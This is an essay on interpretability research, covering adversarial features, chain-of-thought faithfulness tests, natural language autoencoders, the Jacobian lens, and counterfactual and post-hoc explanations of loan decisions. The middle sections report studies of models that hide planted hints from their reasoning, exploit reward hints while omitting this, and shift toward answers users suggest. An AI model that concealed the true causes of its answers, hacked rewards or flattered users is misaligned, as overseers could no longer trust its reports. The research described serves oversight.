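The proof is sound, but it doesn't apply to anything a trained network computes. A network consists of a finite file of weights and a finite program for using them. Together with a note of which number to check, the file and program give an exact, finite description of any distinction the network computes among its states. No network or other computer program could therefore compute a property that has no finite description.

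Pierucci and colleagues concede part of this. Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have a finite number of states, N, and 2ᴺ properties. Each property has a finite description, even if that description is just a list of the states that have the property. The remaining difference is that some properties have short descriptions and others have only long ones.

Even this gap is less relevant to trained networks than it looks. Ten 16-bit activations have 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, and specifying an arbitrary property takes one bit, a yes or no, for each state. But a network with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes up only 1.6 × 10¹² bits, which are enough to specify anything it does with the ten activations. The distinctions it draws are thus a tiny and very unusual selection from the possible ones. We learn almost nothing about that selection by counting the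 possible distinctions, and Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that what trained models represent is an empirical question.

A description of 1.6 trillion bits is still too long for a person to use, and nobody has proved that a shorter one always exists. A short description isn't always enough either. Security software detects tampering by computing a digital fingerprint for a file, and the program that does this can fit on a page or two. "The fingerprint begins with a zero" describes a property briefly and exactly, but nobody can tell whether a file has that property by looking at it, and as far as anyone knows the files that have it share nothing else of interest. If a network used a distinction like this, people could understand how it worked but couldn't apply it without doing the calculation. It is unclear whether to call such a concept alien, since there may be nothing more to understand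 about it.

### Features that people do not notice

The best empirical candidates for alien concepts come from adversarial examples in image recognition. These are inputs that someone has changed, usually very slightly, so that a network gets them wrong. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) discusses a famous one, in which the network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After researchers added a faint pattern that looks like random noise, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon with even greater confidence.

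Researchers had tended to regard such errors as flukes. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that many of them arise because networks use features that really do help to classify images but that people don't notice. Suppose there are two classes, and let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature f assigns a number to each image x, scaled so that the average is zero. The feature is useful if

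E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E means the average over all images. In other words, f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change to each image. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the opponent can always shift f by 0.5 in the wrong direction. The average then falls to −0.2, and the feature points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature like this useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it has no reason to avoid such features.

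To test whether non-robust features are useful by themselves, researchers built a training set in which the labels looked wrong. They altered each of a set of ordinary photographs slightly until a trained network assigned it to a different class, then labeled it as that class. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labeled a cat, although anyone could see it was a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

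The researchers made two versions of the set. In one, they chose each picture's new class at random, so the visible content of a picture was almost no guide to its label. In the other, they gave every class a fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled cats. Visible features did predict the labels in this version, but a network that relied on them would give wrong answers on the final test.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
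|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The new networks had evidently learned something about real cats from pictures that people would call dogs. But the alterations might have added faint traces of visible cat features. Ilyas and colleagues report that a later analysis found a small effect of this kind in the version with random labels. This is less of a concern in the version with fixed labels, where the visible features still pointed strongly to the wrong answer.

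In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the photographs to keep mainly the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network much harder to fool, so the weakness depends at least partly on the data, not just on the training method.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. This holds only if "meaningful" means stated in terms of what people naturally see, so it does not prove that some explanations are out of reach. People worked out how bats navigate using cries that humans can't hear, and a non-robust feature might similarly turn out to be a faint texture that researchers could amplify and describe. The experiment shows that people overlook these features, but the researchers did not test whether people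 could learn what they are.

### How strange the features are

Some adversarial examples involve no useful features. Ilyas and colleagues mention some constructed by the computer scientist Preetum Nakkiran. A new network trained on these can't learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. These mistakes give no reason to think that the network has a concept we lack.

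*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether even the features that Ilyas and colleagues found are real, arguing that if they were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network relies on something we know about, but gives it more weight than we would and detects it in a way that is easy to disrupt.

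People may also be more sensitive to adversarial images than they appear to be. Boge discusses experiments in which Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could predict which wrong label a network would give an adversarial image. He replies that these images were a selected group in which human and machine recognition still partly agreed. In other cases the two differ more. For example, heavier simulated snow on a photograph hides more of the object from people but isn't generally more likely to fool the network. Both points can be correct, because adversarial images are a varied group. Predicting a network's mistake is also easier than noticing the feature that caused it, so these experiments don't show how much of a non-robust feature people can perceive.

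Boge finds it "quite a stretch" to conclude from adversarial examples that networks have concepts alien to us. He imagines an escaped convict who gets past a police officer by wearing a little make-up. We wouldn't explain the officer's mistake by saying that he had alien concepts. Boge thinks networks instead have functional concept proxies, internal structures that function like concepts in some tasks but not in others. In one study, switching off the units that corresponded to trees in an image-generating network removed the trees from its pictures. But the network also had units that produced meaningless smudges, which Boge takes as a sign that it had learned correlations between pixels rather than how objects such as trees relate to other things.

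This is a reasonable objection to calling such structures concepts in the full human sense, but it has less bearing on whether people can understand them. Boge's proxies still count as machine concepts, and a fragile proxy may be easy or hard to describe. The police officer's mistake shows that his method of recognising people is fragile, but not whether anyone could explain it.

Boge thinks proxies could let a network make good scientific predictions by picking up a real regularity for which no human being yet has a concept. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans problem," in contrast to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his trainer. Researchers use Clever Hans's name for networks that succeed by relying on accidental features of their data.

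His examples so far involve regularities that physicists already knew. In one study, researchers trained a network to recognise simulated collisions involving a hypothetical particle. They then reweighted the data so that the particle's mass no longer distinguished these collisions from others, and in one version of the simulation the network did no better than guessing. Another network, SciNet, had to compress a record of a pendulum's past positions into three numbers and use them to predict its later position. One number tracked the damping (how quickly the swings die away), another tracked the spring constant in the pendulum's equation, and the third hardly did anything.

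SciNet was easy to interpret because the researchers knew which two quantities to plot its numbers against. Boge points out that they would have had no such guide if SciNet had discovered a quantity unknown to physics. He calls this problem contingent, meaning that nothing about neural networks makes it inevitable, but he expects it to be hard to overcome when a network's success depends on many new concepts at once. He compares it to quantum mechanics, whose strange concepts took physicists a long time to develop, though they eventually succeeded.

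### Whether networks arrive at the same concepts

The problem might shrink as networks improve. If the world has a structure that any good learner eventually finds, networks and people should end up with similar concepts. Huh and colleagues proposed a version of this idea for networks, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. As Pierucci and colleagues summarise it, increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data and for different purposes. For example, a network trained on pictures and one trained on text might both place "dog" nearer to "wolf" than to "teapot".

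The evidence that networks converge depends on how researchers measure similarity. Some common measures give large networks high scores partly because of their size, since even random numbers can seem to match when there are many activations and few examples. Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for size and, according to Pierucci and colleagues, found much weaker evidence that networks converge on the same overall arrangement, though agreement about close neighbours persisted. For instance, two networks might agree on which pictures most resemble a given spaniel but disagree on whether dogs as a group are closer to horses or to birds. Gröger, Wen and Brbić call their more modest claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

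Either hypothesis could be true even if people can't understand what the networks share. Agreement between networks is evidence that what they learned reflects the data rather than an accident of one training run. People might have learned the same thing, and one proposal is that features shared by independently trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain. Testing this requires comparing networks with people, because networks could also agree on a distinction for which people have no concept.

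Adversarial examples show that networks can share features that people overlook. A picture altered to fool one network often fools others trained separately. Ilyas and colleagues trained five networks of different designs on their deliberately mislabelled pictures, which they had altered using a network called ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. This suggests that the networks relied on similar non-robust features, although people looking at the same pictures saw only dogs with the wrong labels.

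Differences between networks are also poor evidence that their concepts are beyond human understanding. The networks that learned modular addition mostly used different frequencies, but people can understand all of them.

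## Explanations that models give in words

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons and get a reply in ordinary English, without first having to learn a machine concept from examples. The reply may be false, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 while adding 36 and 59. Haiku gave that explanation after it had answered, but many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. A model processes what it has already written as it produces each new word-piece, so the chain of thought can affect the answer and might be a better guide to how the model reached it.

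### Planting a hint

Nobody knows all the causes of a model's answer, so researchers add one and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that favours one option, and take the cases where the answer switches to that option. Then they count how many of those chains of thought mention the hint.

Turpin and colleagues used this approach in 2023. They added hints to their prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the models' answers shifted but their explanations left out the cause. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.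 The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), including some from early 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from an answer key somebody had obtained without permission. The text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, which Young used as a judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of them. A second procedure, which accepted any chain of thought with a telltale phrase such as "the professor said" and sent the rest to a panel of three other models, put the figure at 82.6%.

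| Model | Phrases, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.2% | 56.9% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
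| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one measure and seventh by the other. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge but 39% in Chen and colleagues' test. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge may have counted more statements as acknowledgements, and that the model may have changed between the two tests. The rate for the professor hint was 53.9% with the judge and 97.3% with the other procedure, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor without stating that the professor's opinion determined the answer. With the judge, rates ranged from 35.5% for the hint about an earlier conversation to 79.4% for the one about the stolen answer key.

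Some of the chains of thought that seem to omit the hint's influence may be accurate. If a model changes its answer for an unrelated reason and picks at random among the other three options, it will choose the hinted one a third of the time even though the hint had no influence. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using only open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint.

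A person who sees only the final answer learns even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains in Young's study mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. Young thinks the models suppress mention of the hint, but his prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so some may have left it out just to keep the reply short.

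### Leaving out a cause

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats an incomplete explanation as an unfaithful one. They ran the test on three small models, and it labelled at least 80% of the chains unfaithful. They then tested the same chains in other ways, including replacing the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have been contributing to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many of their settings, and for 60% in one.

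Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single chains are often incomplete. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach about 90% in 16 attempts, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.9. People normally read only one chain. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the prompt's metadata or in marks beside the options.

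The distinction between an incomplete explanation and a misleading one is sound, and it applies equally to the reasons given for refusing a mortgage. But if a hint changed the model's answer, the reader needs to know about the hint. A chain of thought that gives chemical reasons for option C but omits the professor's hint misleads anyone who wants to know why the model chose C over the answer it would otherwise have given.

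Such a chain can still be one of the causes of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints sometimes work partly through chains that never mention them. The hint presumably biases the argument towards C, and the argument then leads the model to answer C. In that case, the text is both a rationalisation and a step in the computation. Young reports that when Lanham and colleagues cut chains short or inserted mistakes, the effect on the answers varied considerably from task to task.

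### Explanations that people like

Training may encourage models to leave awkward causes out of their explanations. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies, or have another model predict the ratings, and then train the model to produce replies that score well. The raters see the text but not the activations, so this training favours true explanations only to the extent that raters can recognise false ones from the text. Suppose a model picks C because a professor recommended it. It could say so, or it could write a tidy derivation of C. Most raters would probably prefer the derivation, and training would then make derivations more likely whether or not they influenced the choice.

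There is some evidence of this pressure in the answers themselves. Young cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which five assistants trained on human feedback consistently shifted towards answers that users had suggested. But explanations can be inaccurate even when nobody rates them. Chen and colleagues studied models whose training rewarded only the final answers, regardless of whether the written reasoning was true. The models learned to exploit hints to get the reward, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

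One remedy would be to reward models for mentioning hints. Zaman and Srivastava warn that this could train models to mention hints without making them any better at reporting what decided the answer. A model might learn to always write that it had considered the professor's view, even when the view made no difference, and Young's phrase matching would accept this. To reward true explanations directly, a trainer would have to know the real causes of the answer. A trainer who plants a hint knows one of them, but nobody knows the causes of most decisions.

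The hint experiments don't show how much of the omission comes from rewarding explanations that people like, because the models differ in many other ways. Model size seems to explain little of the omission, at least among Young's 12 models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

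### Turning activations into text and back

Another approach derives the explanation from the model's activations instead of from what the model has learned to write for its readers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The input is the list of activations in one layer at one word-piece. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives this list in place of an ordinary embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that makes the rebuilt list more accurate, and adjusts the reconstructor to improve its accuracy too.

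The researchers measure success as the fraction of the variation in the activations that the rebuilt lists capture:

score = 1 − (error of the rebuilt lists) / (error of always guessing the average list)

Each error is an average of squared distances. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt lists have an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

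This reward does not depend on what people like, but it doesn't require readable text either, so the two copies could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had told to imagine what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text even as the score rose. When the researchers later paraphrased the explanations or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so the text's ordinary meaning seems to carry most of the information. But because of the training on summaries, the explanations already sounded like insights into a model's thinking before the verbaliser was rewarded for accuracy.

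The researchers therefore checked some of the explanations by other means. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

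They also edited explanations and fed the results back into the model. In one test, Opus completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before Opus had started the next line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to Opus's activations, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were garbled.

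In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations did mention it, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in them made odd answers more common. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, Opus's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version.

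### What a good reconstruction proves

These explanations often contain false statements. For example, the verbaliser's explanation for a passage about Korean history included the false claim that the text named a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme of an explanation is more reliable than its details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring word-pieces. But they could establish this only for claims about the input text, which anyone can read. Claims about what the model was planning or suspected matter most, and nobody can check them this way.

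*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a high reconstruction score shows only that the text contains enough information to rebuild the activations, just as a library's shelf mark identifies one book without describing its contents. In tests reported in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true account of a set of activations scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

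An explanation can also help the reconstructor by repeating the input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that quoted, on average, 11 word-pieces in a row from the original text. The variant scored about 0.8, but a reconstructor that saw only the last 12 word-pieces of the text, with no explanation, scored 0.64. The researchers don't consider this a serious problem at present, because the variant did as well as the ordinary version on most of their other tests. Still, much of a good score can come from what the model has just read, which a person could learn by reading the same text.

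In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to improve the reward by having the reconstructor predict the whole range of activations that would fit an explanation, instead of a single list of numbers. They report that this slows the growth of false claims and bad writing during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge another risk, which this change does not remove. Because the verbaliser is a complete language model, it could use the activations to work out something plausible that the original model never worked out.

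### Words that a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which ranks the words and word fragments in a model's vocabulary without using a second model to write an explanation. The lens again takes as input the list of activations in one layer at one word-piece. The top-ranked entries are those that the activations tend to make the model produce, either immediately or later.

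To build the lens, the researchers measured how a tiny change in each activation would alter the activations in the model's last layer, at the same word-piece and at all later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. The effects in a single text might depend on peculiarities of that text, so they averaged the tables from 1,000 texts. If h is the list of activations and J is the averaged table for its layer, then

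scores = W · norm(J h)

where norm rescales the result and W is the model's own last step, which turns activations into a score for each word-piece. Suppose, leaving out the rescaling, that a layer has two activations, 3 and 1. If an increase of 1 in the first usually raises the score of "spider" by 2, and the same increase in the second lowers it by 1, then "spider" scores 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. If the effects on "ant" are 0.5 and 1, "ant" scores 2.5 and ranks lower.

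Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the lens in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the "spider" component of the activations for the "ant" component, the answer became 6. Similar swaps on 50 such questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers directly did, so the "spider" component probably didn't just represent the answer 8.

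Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few of these word components can reproduce. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it has a large effect on what the model can report. The researchers asked Sonnet to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. When they swapped one concept's inside part for another's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely replies in 59% of trials. This fell to 5% when they swapped the outside parts, although those contained about 93% of the variation.

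Other tasks hardly use the J-space. In one experiment, Sonnet read a passage in Spanish and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked Sonnet to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens in both cases, so a word in the lens may have no influence on the task. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic lists fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts among the abilities that do not need the J-space.

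Blocking the strongest J-space components also cut scores on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests. Sonnet's performance on math problems fell much less when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. If so, a chain of thought can help produce the answer, as it appears to, even if it leaves out other causes.

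Training a model to write about its reasons can also change its behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on honesty when someone interrupted it in the middle of a task. They then tested it without interruptions on reports about software bugs that a model had faked. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the components for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the score rose again to 0.22. However, the training rewarded reflections based on chosen principles, not accurate reports of causes.

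The lens finds only concepts named by a single word-piece, so "prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in a text) appears as two unrelated entries. It also doesn't show how the concepts fit together, so a list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several different thoughts. In roughly the first third of the layers, its output is mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful habit might become automatic and bypass the J-space. Most of their evidence comes from Claude models, whose weights are not public, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model.

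### How much words can cover

The figures of 60% to 80% for the autoencoders and at most 10% for the J-space describe variation in the activations. They don't measure how much of a model's computation people can put into words, because the amount of variation is a poor guide to importance. The J-space experiments show that a small part of the variation can decide the answer. The autoencoder's score also includes what the reconstructor gets from quotations, and it would fall if the explanations were shorter or the reconstructor were worse, even if the model being explained stayed the same.

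People can also describe some of what lies outside the J-space in words. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and Sonnet gave the right length. Sonnet used line length, an ordinary concept, in both tasks. The J-space contains what a model is ready to say, and people may be able to describe much more of the model than that.

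Some of what remains might be xeno-representations. At some points the lens's top-ranked words make no sense to the researchers, who don't know whether they are looking at noise, concepts with longer names, or something they fail to recognise. Words can express some of the computation, including intermediate steps that change the answer, but researchers don't know how much. To estimate that, they would need a way to divide a model's computation into steps and weigh how much each one matters, and they have not agreed on one.

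## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

People whose bank has refused them a loan usually want to know why and what they can do about it, rather than how much of the model's computation can be put into words. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that an explanation can help such people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, or show them what to change to get a better result next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

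What causes a decision may not justify it. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a man called John who suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he puts other people at risk and could have asked his doctor for a test. To justify it, he would need what philosophers call a normative reason, one that counts in favour of the act by some standard.

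Even if a bank's model has no motives, what causes it to refuse a loan can differ from what would justify the refusal. A missed payment may lead to a refusal only because the model gives missed payments far too much weight. A refusal may also be right for a reason that didn't affect the model's decision, such as the applicant being unable to afford the repayments.

### What would have changed the decision

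A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to differ. Suppose a bank scores its applicants with this formula and approves everyone who scores 0 or above:

score = 0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments − 1

An applicant with an income of 30,000 and one missed payment scores 1.2 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.3, and the bank refuses the loan. The bank can truthfully explain the decision in two ways. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of 37,500, which would have raised the score to 0, or with no missed payment, which would have raised it to 0.2.

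Anyone can find these answers with school algebra. For a neural network, Wachter and colleagues search for them, using much the same procedure that trains a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. They look for the altered file x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f is the model, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far the altered file is from the real one. The first term penalises altered files that miss the needed score, and the second penalises those that differ a lot from the real file. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In practice the researchers raise λ step by step until the score is close enough to y′.

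For the distance they suggest adding up the changes in all the variables, after dividing each change by how much that variable typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of people's values from the median. Say it is 10,000 for income and 1 for missed payments. If only the income may change, then with λ at 10 the best file has an income of about 34,400, which still scores −0.125. The income rises to about 37,200 with λ at 100 and about 37,470 with λ at 1,000, so the search gets closer to the right answer as λ increases.

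The explanation the applicant gets depends on how the bank measures distance. With these deviations, earning 7,500 more is a change of 0.75 and removing the missed payment is a change of 1, so the higher income is closer. In a town where incomes vary half as much, the same rise is a change of 1.5, and the missed payment becomes the nearest explanation, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. (If more than half of applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and the bank has to choose another scale.) Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering which facts they can change, since an applicant cannot undo a missed payment.

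The altered file must also describe a possible person. If the search could change missed payments by fractions, the nearest solution would be an applicant with 0.4 missed payments. A similar problem arose when Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for Black, but the first search returned files with race values of 0.3 or −0.4. When the researchers allowed only 0 and 1, the nearest file for each Black student in their examples changed the student's race to white. One of these students had an earlier grade average of 2.4 and an exam score of 28.5. The nearest file with an average predicted grade had an earlier grade average of 2.6, an exam score of 35.7 and race recorded as white.

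Such a result is evidence that the model's treatment of that student depends on race, and finding it doesn't require inspecting the model's 941 weights. But Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still matter when a counterfactual leaves it unchanged, because each counterfactual describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

Counterfactual explanations also need inputs that mean something to people. Researchers make adversarial examples by searching for the smallest change to an input that alters a network's output. In one case, slight changes to the pixels in a picture of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon. A list of those changes would be a true counterfactual explanation, but no one could use it. Wachter and colleagues concede that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions about images. The method therefore avoids the question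 of whether a model follows a logic of its own only when the input is a short list of facts that people already understand, such as income and missed payments.

### A rule that is easy to read and hard to defend

Suppose the bank's analysts find that applicants who type their names entirely in lower case repay their loans less often, and that the model predicts better if it subtracts 0.4 from their scores. A woman with an income of 30,000 and no missed payments would have scored 0.2, but she typed her name in lower case and scores −0.2. The counterfactual method still works as well. The bank would have approved her if she had used capital letters, or if she had earned 35,000. She can retype her name in seconds, but neither statement explains why capital letters should decide who gets a loan. The bank might also tell her only about the 35,000, and then she would never learn that her typing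 mattered.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable if people can inspect it but still can't understand its rules. They call it nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but the statistical relationships behind them defy intuition. The bank's new formula is nonintuitive but not inscrutable, since it contains four numbers and anyone can read it. A network with millions of weights that used only income and missed payments could be inscrutable without relying on anything strange. Selbst and Barocas use "unintuitive" for a result that people don't expect but easily understand once somebody explains it, a description that fits move 37 in AlphaGo's game against Lee Sedol.

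A good description of a model's rules deals with inscrutability, but if the model is nonintuitive, people need to know why the rules are what they are. Selbst and Barocas think that calls for explanation have mostly overlooked this because people can usually see the reason intuitively. When a bank explains that it counted a missed payment, applicants understand why a lender would care, so nobody notices that the bank didn't give the reason.

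Intuition suggests several explanations for the rule about capital letters, but no way to choose between them. People who don't bother with capitals may also be careless about bills. Or the rule may pick out people who apply on an old phone, or people whose first language uses a script without capitals, such as Arabic or Hindi. The rule looks sensible if the explanation is carelessness, but like ethnic discrimination if it is language. Selbst and Barocas point out that machine learning is valuable largely because it finds true patterns that people would not have imagined, and intuition helps least with those patterns.

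They propose looking at how people built the model. The woman, or a regulator acting for her, could ask what other variables the bank tried, why it kept this one, and whether anyone checked how the rule affects people who grew up writing Arabic. Records of these choices can't make a bad rule good, and a careful team can still produce an unfair model. But unlike the formula, the records contain facts that would help to decide between the stories. Translating a network completely into human terms would have the same limitation as the formula, because it would supply more rules like the one about capital letters.

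### Explanations fitted after the fact

A bank can show an applicant its formula if the formula is short. If its model is a large network, the bank may use a second program to explain each decision afterwards. A popular one, LIME, fits a simple weighted sum to the network's results for files similar to the applicant's and reports the weights. Another, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory to give each fact about the applicant a share of the result. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu illustrate the rule with two friends who share a taxi. If Alice books first, the fare is 10 dollars, and Bob adds another 10 when he joins. If Bob books first, the fare is 15 dollars because his rating is worse, and Alice adds 5 when she joins. Each friend's share is the average of what they add in the two orders, so Alice pays 7.50 dollars and Bob pays 12.50.

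For the first loan applicant, this kind of sharing starts from a comparison with a typical customer, who has an income of 40,000, no missed payments and a score of 0.6. The applicant's score is 0.9 lower, with 0.4 of the difference due to the lower income and 0.5 to the missed payment. When a formula simply adds up the effect of each factor, these shares are the same whichever factor is changed first.

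In *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, Babic and Cohen (2023) object that such explanations are not unique, not sincere, and produced only after the fact. They call the programs "insincere-by-design" because people who ask why they were refused expect the actual reasons, but get the output of a different model that happens to match the first one's decision. In their view, such explanations can't guide people's plans, reveal the real grounds of a decision, or show whether blame is appropriate.

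Some of this criticism would also rule out good explanations. In the later article with Savulescu, they object that LIME would give one applicant, Steve, different weights from another, Stacey, because a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere. But if a higher income helps people on 30,000 and makes no difference to people on 90,000, applicants on those two incomes should get different explanations, and neither explanation is a rationalisation. A better objection is that local approximations aren't unique. Wachter and colleagues show that they can give very different estimates of a variable's importance even when the model has only one variable, and a refused applicant has no way of knowing which approximation the bank used.

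Feature attribution methods assign each input a share of a model's result. Such a method is complete if the shares add up to the whole difference between that result and the result for a comparison case, and linear if the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. SHAP is both. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, a complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at simple questions about the model, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the score.

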